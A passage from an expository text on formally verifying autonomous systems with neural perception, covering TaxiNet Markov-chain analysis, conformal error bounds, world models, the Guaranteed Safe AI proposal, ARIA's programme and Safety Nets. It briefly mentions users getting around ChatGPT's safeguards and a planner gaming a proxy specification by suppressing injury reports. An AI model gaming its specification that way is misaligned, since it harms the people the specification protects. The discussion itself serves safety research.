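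The matrices, the controller and the aircraft model together form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. The controller wrongly turns right if TaxiNet reports the centre band and a left heading, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if TaxiNet reports a position left of the line with a straight or left heading, which adds 0.010 to the probability of a wrong right turn. The table shows part of the chain, calculated from the model's published code.

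| Current state | Command | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | Straight | 0.614 | No change |
| | Turn left | 0.121 | Left band, pointing left |
| | Turn right | 0.266 | Right band, pointing right |
| Right band, pointing right | Turn left | 0.764 | Right band, pointing straight |
| | Straight | 0.199 | Far-right band, pointing right |
| | Turn right | 0.037 | Past 35 degrees |
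| Far-right band, pointing right | Turn left | 0.803 | Far-right band, pointing straight |
| | Straight | 0.172 | Off the taxiway |
| | Turn right | 0.026 | Past 35 degrees |

The aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The probability of leaving on the right in three steps is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. On the left it is about 0.00006, so the total is about 0.9%. The same calculation gives a 1.7% chance of turning past 35 degrees within three steps. PRISM can analyse a horizon of 30 in less than a tenth of a second.

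The calculation also shows that the danger comes from uneven errors in TaxiNet's heading estimates. TaxiNet mistakes a straight heading for a left one 14 times as often as for a right one, so the controller tends to turn right unnecessarily. Once the aircraft points right, TaxiNet often fails to detect this. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why TaxiNet does better on left headings. Its overall heading accuracy of 70% does not reveal this asymmetry, but developers who know about it can collect more images taken while the aircraft points right.

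A failure rate of 0.9% in three steps would rule out any real use. But the model is very coarse (a single turn moves the aircraft 3.2 metres sideways), so its results are more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how often an aircraft would leave a taxiway.

### Confidence intervals and a guard

The probabilities in the matrices are estimated from a finite number of images, so they are uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate how much this uncertainty affects the result. FACT computes an interval for the failure probability from the raw counts, at a chosen confidence level. They used levels from 95% to 99%. FACT could not analyze more than three control steps within two hours.

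Even that result required leaving out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as a right one. The absence of this error from 2,101 images does not show that it is impossible. In a smaller model that could be analyzed both with and without such errors, leaving them out changed the intervals very little.

They also tested a run-time guard, which rejects images that TaxiNet is likely to misread. Using 5,554 other images, they searched for combinations of TaxiNet's internal values that occurred only when its output was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One combination matched 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. The system discards any image that matches one of these combinations and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

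Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Among these, TaxiNet classified right headings correctly 63% of the time, up from 52%. The probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps fell from 0.91% to 0.40%, and FACT's intervals became narrower.

The model treats each image as passing or failing independently, so the predicted probability of ten rejections in a row is about three in 100 million. But low sun could spoil all ten images, just as fog could make the train detector miss several frames. The system would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

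### What the table assumes about the images

The chain has the same problem, because it draws a fresh error at each step that depends only on the aircraft's current state. Multiplying 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172 is correct only if the three misreadings have no common cause other than that state. If glare causes all three, the same matrices would allow a probability as high as 0.172, about 19 times the calculated value. FACT's intervals do not cover this possibility, because they reflect only the limited number of images.

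The chain also treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a single matrix for both would be more precise. They also explicitly assume that the 11,108 images are representative of those in use and that there is no distribution shift.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) examines how lighting affects TaxiNet's errors. It divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate matrix for each group, this time combining position and heading. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The table gives some of the counts.

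| True state | TaxiNet's estimate | Bright images | Dark images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Correct | 964 | 499 |
| | Centre, pointing left | 44 | 621 |
| Centre, pointing right | Correct | 258 | 84 |
| | Centre, straight | 3 | 188 |
| Left band, straight | Correct | 475 | 125 |
| | Centre, pointing left | 39 | 765 |

In the dark, TaxiNet is more likely to report that a correctly aligned aircraft points left than to report its heading correctly. The controller responds by turning right, which is the first step on the most likely path off the taxiway. But the largest error in the table is harmless. When the aircraft is in the left band and TaxiNet reports that it is in the centre and pointing left, the controller turns right, as it would have done with the correct estimate.

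### Separate tables for separate conditions

Watson and colleagues propose analysing each condition as its own scenario, which here lasts 20 steps. For every starting state, PRISM computes the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of ending in each of the other states. The results for two scenarios in a row then combine as

failure probability = b₁ + A₁b₂,

where b₁ and b₂ list the failure probabilities of the two scenarios for each starting state, and A₁ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another during the first scenario without failing. Failure means exceeding either the 8-metre or the 35-degree limit. The figures below assume that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%, and that the remaining probability falls on the worst possible states.

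| Light during the two scenarios | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix gives a figure close to the average of the all-bright and all-dark results. But an airport that relied on it would overestimate the risk in good light by a factor of ten and badly underestimate it in the dark.

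Nobody can know in advance when clouds will pass over. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the aircraft's starting state that holds again after every scenario, provided that the aircraft has not failed. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε when this condition holds, then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright and dark scenarios in any order, they proved this with ε = 0.306, so the probability of a failure is at most 52% over two scenarios and 84% over five. For bright light only, they proved it with ε = 0.01, which limits the probability of a failure over ten scenarios to 9.6%. These limits are valid for the model, but they can be well above the true worst case.

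The remedy covers only conditions that somebody has listed and photographed, and a wet taxiway may need another matrix. It still assumes that errors depend only on the aircraft's state and the lighting.

### Deriving what the network must do

The analysis can also work backward from the safety requirement P to calculate which errors the network may make. This uses assume-guarantee reasoning, the rule for combining contracts. If the controller and aircraft satisfy P whenever the estimates satisfy an assumption A, and the camera and network produce estimates that satisfy A, then the whole system satisfies P.

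In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed this division for a car that must stop at a red light. One contract requires the car to stop within three seconds once the network reports red. The other concerns the network, and they suggested proving it separately for many small regions around known inputs. They had already proved 177 such regions for ACAS Xu. For images outside every proved region, they proposed run-time guards that make the car take a fail-safe action.

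*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the assumption from the rest of the system rather than from the network. In its smallest TaxiNet model, the aircraft has three possible positions and three headings, and the estimates may take any of the nine combinations, however wrong. An algorithm marks every failure, then works backwards to mark each state from which the aircraft's own movement leads to a failure. It then forbids every estimate that leads to a marked state. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that it forbids no more than is needed to prevent failure.

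Suppose that the aircraft is right of the centre band and pointing right. In this model, only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- centre, pointing right
- right, pointing straight
- right, pointing right.

The last of these is correct, and the other two are harmless errors. With the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues list for this model, TaxiNet gives the correct estimate in this state about 31% of the time and one of the three acceptable estimates about 74% of the time. It therefore violates even this lenient requirement in about a quarter of cases, so it cannot be proved to satisfy the assumption. The derived requirements are still useful for training and testing, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses them to help define what the network must do.

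The system can also check the assumption while the aircraft is moving. The aircraft's true position is unavailable then, so Păsăreanu and colleagues generated a stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. For example, if the aircraft starts on the line and the controller turns right, the next estimate must be one that makes the controller turn left. This check has 7 states for three positions and 301 states for 101 positions. The larger check took 82 seconds to generate.

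If an estimate breaks the assumption, the system aborts. PRISM verified that, with this rule, the aircraft in the model never exceeds either limit. The guarantee doesn't involve probabilities or images, and it holds for any network, camera or weather. It depends on the models of the controller and the aircraft, and it assumes that stopping is safe. The practical drawback is that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

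### Error limits for each region

When estimates are continuous numbers, the assumption can take the form of a limit on their error. Consider a car y metres to the right of the lane centre. The network's estimate of y is off by e, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated distance. The new position is

y′ = y − (y + e)/2 = (y − e)/2.

If the error never exceeds 2 metres in either direction, a car that starts within 2 metres of the centre stays there, because y′ then lies between −2 and 2. Researchers call such a limit on the error a perception contract.

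Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, calculated limits of this kind for a simulated electric vehicle that uses the network LaneNet to find its lane. They divided the vehicle's possible states into regions and fitted a linear formula to the network's estimates in each one, to capture any regular bias. They then calculated how far an estimate could lie from this formula before the controller would break a chosen safety condition. The resulting ranges are simple enough for a person to read, and the program checker CBMC can verify them together with the controller's actual code.

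The safety condition strongly affects how much error the contract allows. Hsieh and colleagues required that the vehicle's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. In the example above, this means the car must never move further from the centre. At y = 1, the rule permits e to lie anywhere between −1 and 3. At y = 0.1, it permits only −0.1 to 0.3, so an error of 11 centimetres can break it even though the car is far from the edge of the lane.

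The proof applies only if the network's estimates stay within the permitted ranges. Hsieh and colleagues measure the share of simulated images for which this holds, rather than trying to prove it. The share exceeded 90% under some conditions but was lower in parts of the state space, partly because the safety condition was strict. They warn against treating this share as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because it depends on how they sampled positions and lighting, and an estimate outside the range does not necessarily lead to an accident.

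### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a limit that holds with a stated probability. Suppose engineers drive the car 99 times and record the largest error in each run. They take the 95th smallest of these 99 values, say 0.4 metres, as the limit. In a new run under the same conditions, the error stays within 0.4 metres throughout with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with N runs and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the kth smallest value, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

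The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new run's largest error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. Only whole runs must be exchangeable, so the errors within one run may depend on one another in any way. For example, the method allows glare that lasts for fifty frames, which violates the assumptions of the TaxiNet chain.

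A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is then within 1/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.7 metres of it after one step and 0.55 metres after two, and it never goes beyond 1 metre. Reachability analysis does this kind of calculation for more complicated systems by computing a set that contains every possible state at each step. The same 95% applies to the result, so the car stays in these sets for the whole run with at least that probability.

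A single error limit for the whole run can be looser than necessary elsewhere if large errors occur only in certain places. Setting a separate limit for each time step and adding up the failure probabilities is worse because it requires so many runs. To keep the total failure probability to 5% over 100 steps, each limit would have to hold with a probability of 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 runs.

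Errors often depend more on the vehicle's state than on time, for instance because images blur at high speed. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed error limits that vary with the state. If the error in the example reaches 0.4 metres only when the car is more than half a metre from the centre, and is at most 0.1 metres elsewhere, the car settles to within about 0.1 metres of the centre instead of 0.4.

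In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extended this to regions defined by several variables at once. A search program chooses the regions and divides the permitted failure probability among them. A set of possible states can overlap several regions, which multiplies the cases to follow, so their algorithm merges similar cases. They tested the method on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley using camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the computed sets of possible states were significantly smaller than those computed with error limits that vary over time.

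A 95% guarantee still allows one run in twenty to break the limits, and guaranteeing a lower failure rate requires many more runs. The guarantee also applies only to new runs from the same source as the recorded ones. If engineers replace the controller, the car will pass through different positions, so they have to collect new runs. They also have to do so if the weather changes, because a run in fog is not exchangeable with runs recorded in sunshine.

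*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore treats deployment as a separate problem. Engineers first build a model of perception from sample runs and derive a safety guarantee from it. They must then check whether the guarantee still holds in the environment where they will use the system. For TaxiNet, that would mean collecting labelled images at the new airport, in the light and weather aircraft will taxi in.

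## Models of the environment and the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A proof that an ACAS Xu network gives the right advisory doesn't show that aircraft stay apart, because separation also depends on how quickly the aircraft respond and on what the other pilot does. These facts belong in the environment model (the E in E, M ⊨ P), which has to describe how the network's outputs change its surroundings and how those surroundings produce its next inputs.

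### Declared operating conditions

Engineers usually begin by declaring where and when the system is meant to work. This declaration is the operational design domain. For the braking car of the earlier example, it might list

- roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less
- daylight
- no rain, snow or fog.

At 14 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in 21 metres. A proof that it always starts to react at least 21 metres from a person standing in its lane therefore shows that it won't hit them.

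Now take a clear, frosty morning. Every declared condition holds, but on ice the car may brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It covers 7 of the 21 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 14 metres for braking, and it reaches the person at

√(14² − 2 · 2 · 14) = 11.8 metres per second,

or about 43 km/h. The proof contains no mistake. It used the braking figure for a dry road throughout the domain, and nobody had excluded ice.

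Adding "no ice" to the list makes the claim true again, but the car then has to check for ice. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the safety property and that the system can check while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but a stronger one may be easier to check. A car can't easily measure the friction of the road 20 metres ahead, but it can measure the air temperature. Requiring at least 5 degrees would keep the car off the road on many mornings when the road had no ice. Designers would also have to test the assumption that roads don't freeze when the air is at 5 degrees or above.

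### Equations for machines, bounds for people

Engineers calculate the stopping distance using a physical equation that gives the car's next state from its current state and the braking command. Other road users follow no such equation, so engineers assume bounds on what they might do.

Suppose the car follows another at the same speed, and the model allows the driver in front to brake at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the front car stops in 14²/16 = 12.25 metres, while the car behind needs 21 metres. A gap of 8.75 metres is therefore enough for any braking the model allows. But if the front car hits a parked lorry, it may stop almost at once, and the gap has to be 21 metres. If the model also lets the front car reverse at any speed, no gap is enough.

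Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommend such bounds for modelling people. The model contains a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier must check the property for each of them. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They also note that behaviour can change in response to the system. If drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, a bound measured before the cars arrived may no longer hold.

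Engineers can also learn a model of drivers from data. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from recorded driving what the drivers were trying to achieve. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that the technique's accuracy depends on the variables the designer chose and on the quantity and quality of the data. A model with no variable for whether a driver is looking at a phone can't learn that such drivers brake late.

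### Simulators and learned dynamics

A simulator can include far more detail than a few equations, but each run tests only one case. To prove something about all cases, a verifier has to calculate with the simulator's formulas, which are often too complicated. One workaround is to train a small network to imitate the simulated motion and give the verifier that network instead.

A VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark does this for a four-rotor drone. One network imitates the drone's motion and another controls it. The property concerns a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that measures how far the system is from its target and must fall at every step. For a car that halves its distance y from the lane centre at each step, V = y² is such a function, because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. If V falls everywhere in a suitably chosen region around the target, the drone returns to the target from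 any point in that region. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool settled more than nine.

The benchmark uses an imitation of the drone's equations because the imitation contains only ReLUs, while the usual equations contain sines and cosines. The proofs therefore hold for the imitation. Extending them to a real drone requires bounding two differences. A verifier might be able to bound the difference between the imitation and the equations, but bounding the difference between the equations and a drone in gusty wind requires test flights.

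### Generating the camera's images

Camera images are harder to model than motion. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024), no established method exists for mathematically describing the range of images a system may encounter in the real world. One substitute is a neural network that generates such images.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, a task like TaxiNet's. Software reduces the picture from a camera on the right wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and the controller sets the steering angle to

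φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues trained a generator that takes the aircraft's true position and heading and produces the image its camera would record. Two more inputs, called latent variables, account for differences between images that position and heading don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The training images were 10,000 views from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of one runway. During training, a second network learned to distinguish the generator's images from the simulator's, while the generator learned to produce images that the second network would misclassify.

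Connecting the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The property can then refer to metres and degrees. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and used zonotopes with branch and bound to find the range of steering angles for each cell. If the position estimates in a cell ran from 1.8 to 2.4 metres and the heading estimate were always zero, for example, φ would lie between −1.78 and −1.33 degrees. The equations of motion are

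p′ = p + vΔt · sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt · tan φ,

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the 5 metres between the front and rear wheels. Applied to a whole cell and its range of steering angles, they give every cell that the aircraft could reach next.

The program marks all cells beyond the runway's edges, which are 10 metres either side of the centre line, and then works backwards to mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach them. The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts in any unmarked cell. The unmarked cells include every position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The result for these cells is inconclusive because calculating with whole cells overestimates where the aircraft can go. A second calculation shows that an aircraft starting on the runway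 within 10 degrees of straight reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

### Measuring what the generator leaves out

These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. To measure how much the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to search its whole range of outputs for the closest match to each training image. A distance of 1 between the two images is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black, though the difference is usually spread over the whole image.

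They used this measure to compare two simpler generators, which they had trained because the original was unsuitable for the verifier. The first learned to copy the original's images, and its worst match differed from the true image by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The second was trained mainly to fool an opposing network, and it produced only views from between the centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any view with a dash in it. The measure revealed this fault because the second generator's distances were clearly larger.

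The measure can't detect conditions that are missing from the training images. If none of the 10,000 training images shows a wet runway, a generator can match them all without ever producing one. A close match also doesn't extend the proof to the true image, because the perception network might respond differently to two nearly identical images. Verifying a small neighbourhood around every generated image would address this second problem, but Katz and colleagues left that to future work, along with other weather and times of day. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first results, because the generator often produced faulty images near the limits. This hardly changed the distances, but any such adjustment removes images from the proof, so engineers have to repeat the measurement each time.

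Three benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 use the same construction. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | What the generator draws | Property | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | The runway of Katz and colleagues | The controller's output stays close to a linear formula | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Distribution shift | Slanted versions of handwritten digits | The classifier still recognises the digit | 72 | 64 | 8 |
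| cGAN | A vehicle at a chosen distance ahead | A second network reads off nearly the same distance | 21 | 8 | 12 |

Each LinearizeNN proof shows that a linear formula can replace the generator and controller in one region, with a stated margin of error. Researchers have struggled to obtain this kind of bounded description by interpreting networks. It is easier here because the joined network has only four inputs and the formula needs to hold only in a small region. Nine of the 13 tools settled all 60 instances, although one of the nine, SobolBox, relies on sampling.

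The cGAN benchmark tests the generator by checking whether a second network's estimate of the distance in the generated picture matches the distance the user requested. The property was false in most instances. A counterexample may mean that the generator put the vehicle at the wrong distance or that the second network estimated the distance incorrectly. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about how a vehicle looks at 20 metres.

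### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, who include Seshia and Wing, want to extend this kind of reasoning from aircraft and cars to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They want this because testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

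A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally based on risk limits that society has agreed on. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and should, where feasible, overestimate what could happen.

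The world model makes it possible to specify outcomes as well as outputs. A rule about outputs could forbid a chemistry assistant from naming any substance on a list of poisons. A rule that its advice must not lead to anyone being harmed requires a model of what people do with the advice and how chemicals affect the body. If the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect, nobody has to understand how the AI system arrived at it.

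Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
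| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomly varied tests |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | Logical formulas with learned definitions of some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
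| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At the highest level for world models, the property doesn't depend on the world. For example, proving that a program sorts any list correctly requires no facts about roads or people.

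A system can also combine levels, for instance with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. In the runway proof, the verifier is at level 9 because its bounds are sound, and the equations of motion can be inspected. But the camera model is a trained black box, which is level 1, and the claim about the aircraft can be no more reliable than that model.

For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full specification inside the operational design domain and a smaller one outside it. Monitors check whether the assumptions about the domain still hold, and a backup system takes over when those assumptions are about to fail. The backup needs its own world model with weaker assumptions. For the car on the frosty road, the backup's task might be to pull over slowly, and its model would have to assume poor brakes.

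### Objections and replies

The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification works on complete sets of rules, which scientists do not have for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with complete rules, he added, nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

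They have three replies. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A guarantee for 1,000 steps holds with a probability of 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is correct, but the value of ε cannot be derived by proof and has to come from comparing predictions with events. That comparison is least informative for rare or unprecedented situations, which this proposal is mainly about.

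Their second reply is that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, while a safety proof has to cover every route. People may also be unable to inspect a model inside an AI system.

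The third reply, and the most convincing, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A reviewer can question a stated braking figure of 7 metres per second squared. But this doesn't show that proofs can replace tests. A car tested on the road in January can encounter ice even if nobody thought to include ice in the model, and a proof based on that model wouldn't cover it.

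Writing specifications is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A specification can use a simpler measure in place of harm, but a capable planner may satisfy it in ways nobody intended. For instance, a plan that stops people from reporting injuries would satisfy a limit on reported injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose starting with narrower tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

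### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, is trying to build tools for this kind of guarantee. Its programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs it.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an advanced AI system act in a safety-critical field only if a verifier had approved its behaviour. The proposed uses included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled this part in late 2025. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), it did so because many of the capabilities were likely to arrive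 soon anyway.

Ammann set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Much of the work concerns world models. Ammann wants a common mathematical language in which a single model can combine continuous motion, the discrete steps of software, probabilities and neural networks. A database would store these models and could reject changes that lack a proof. Other teams are to develop ways for people to review specifications and hidden assumptions. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. These were still aims in May 2026.

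ARIA opened a call for cybersecurity projects on 4 September 2026, seeking teams that will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. Proposals for the first round are due on 31 October, with decisions by 30 November.

Software security needs a smaller world model than a power grid or a clinical trial. The environment is mainly the attacker, and a threat model lists what the attacker can do. Even this list can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers defeated through the physical properties of the hardware. One such attack reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change, which is impossible in a model where only a write instruction can change memory. The red team is therefore important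 because it can find attacks missing from the threat model.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs have been expensive because they require highly specialised labour, which AI systems have begun to supply. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, the proof assistant that TorchLean is built on, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. AI systems also write ordinary software quickly. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She argues that the ability to check such software has not kept up, and that AI-written proofs could help it catch up.

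As with certificates from verifiers, users need to trust only the program that checks the proof, which Dalrymple and colleagues note can be written in a few hundred lines of code. Users can also rely on a checker for Lyapunov functions. An AI system may need a long search to find a suitable function V for a drone, but checking that a given V decreases at every step is much easier.

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the environment model and the specification matter more. One danger is that the model contradicts itself. Suppose one part of a large traffic model assumes that every car travels at 15 metres per second or more, and another part limits every car to 14. No car can satisfy both, so the model permits no traffic, and "no two cars collide" is trivially true. The checker would accept this proof, and so would a reviewer who looked only at the result.

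A specification can also be weaker than its author intended. Dalrymple and colleagues describe AI systems that translate requirements from ordinary language into formal statements and then try to prove them. They propose accepting a translation as correct if the system can prove it and if, like the original, it is useful in proving other statements. This is reasonable evidence for a textbook theorem but much weaker evidence for a safety requirement, because a mistranslation that is too weak is easier to prove than the real requirement.

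AI systems could help find such mistakes by criticising a draft specification, or by producing cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids, so that people can choose the one they meant. Ammann also wants monitors that compare observations with the environment model while the system is in use. If the braking car slows less than its model predicts, the monitor can report the difference before the car next needs to stop for someone.

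None of this reduces the need for measurement. An AI system might detect that the car's operational design domain omits frost, and could redo the proof for an icy road within minutes. But the new proof would still need a braking figure, and somebody would have to get it by driving the car on ice and measuring how far it slides.

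## Designs that limit what must be proved about the network

When nobody can supply a full model of a network, engineers can sometimes design the system so that safety depends on only a few facts about the network. For example, they can store a correction for every mistake the network makes, or let a simpler controller overrule it. Each design still requires some model, so it helps only if that model is easier to obtain than a model of the network.

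### Correcting every mistake

The ACAS Xu networks replaced a table of advisories, so the table supplies the right answer for each of its entries. A Safety Net uses the table to correct a network's errors on those entries. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, run it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the program checks the second table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

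In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets at the German Aerospace Center for two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems. HCAS advises turns and uses 40 networks, each covering 53,792 table entries. VCAS advises climbs and descents and uses nine networks, each covering about 4.05 million entries. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a mistake but is acceptable here because the networks never have to handle an input outside the table.

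| System | Table entries | Network correct | Size of networks | Size of second table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the original table at every entry, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the second table longer.

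Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table for ACAS X, the full family of systems, would need. The totals are about 860 and 18 times smaller, but HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for every 53,792 in HCAS. Stored at one byte per advisory, the HCAS and VCAS tables would take up about 2 and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets that replace them. A more compact format for the second table could reduce VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB, but the HCAS networks alone would still be larger than the HCAS table. The experiment shows that the corrections work, but not how much memory they would save in a real aircraft.

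The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Real distances and angles fall between these points, so the program rounds each input to the nearest one. HCAS spaces its angles 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction to the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 7,000 feet, the program may therefore place the intruder about 550 feet to the side of its true position, and the best advisory for the rounded position may not be the best for the true one. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring entries instead.

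Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that had a stronger guarantee. Its developers divided the continuous inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that every advisory the network could give within a box was consistent with the table. If the verifiers could not confirm this for a box, the developers added that box to the second table. The proof therefore also covered the inputs between the grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

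Neither version requires a model of the network, but someone must still check the original table, because a Safety Net reproduces the table's mistakes. The method also requires a list of all possible inputs, so engineers cannot build a Safety Net for a camera. Even the 8 by 16 grey pixels in the runway experiment, at 256 brightness levels each, allow about 10³⁰⁸ images.

### Networks with built-in limits

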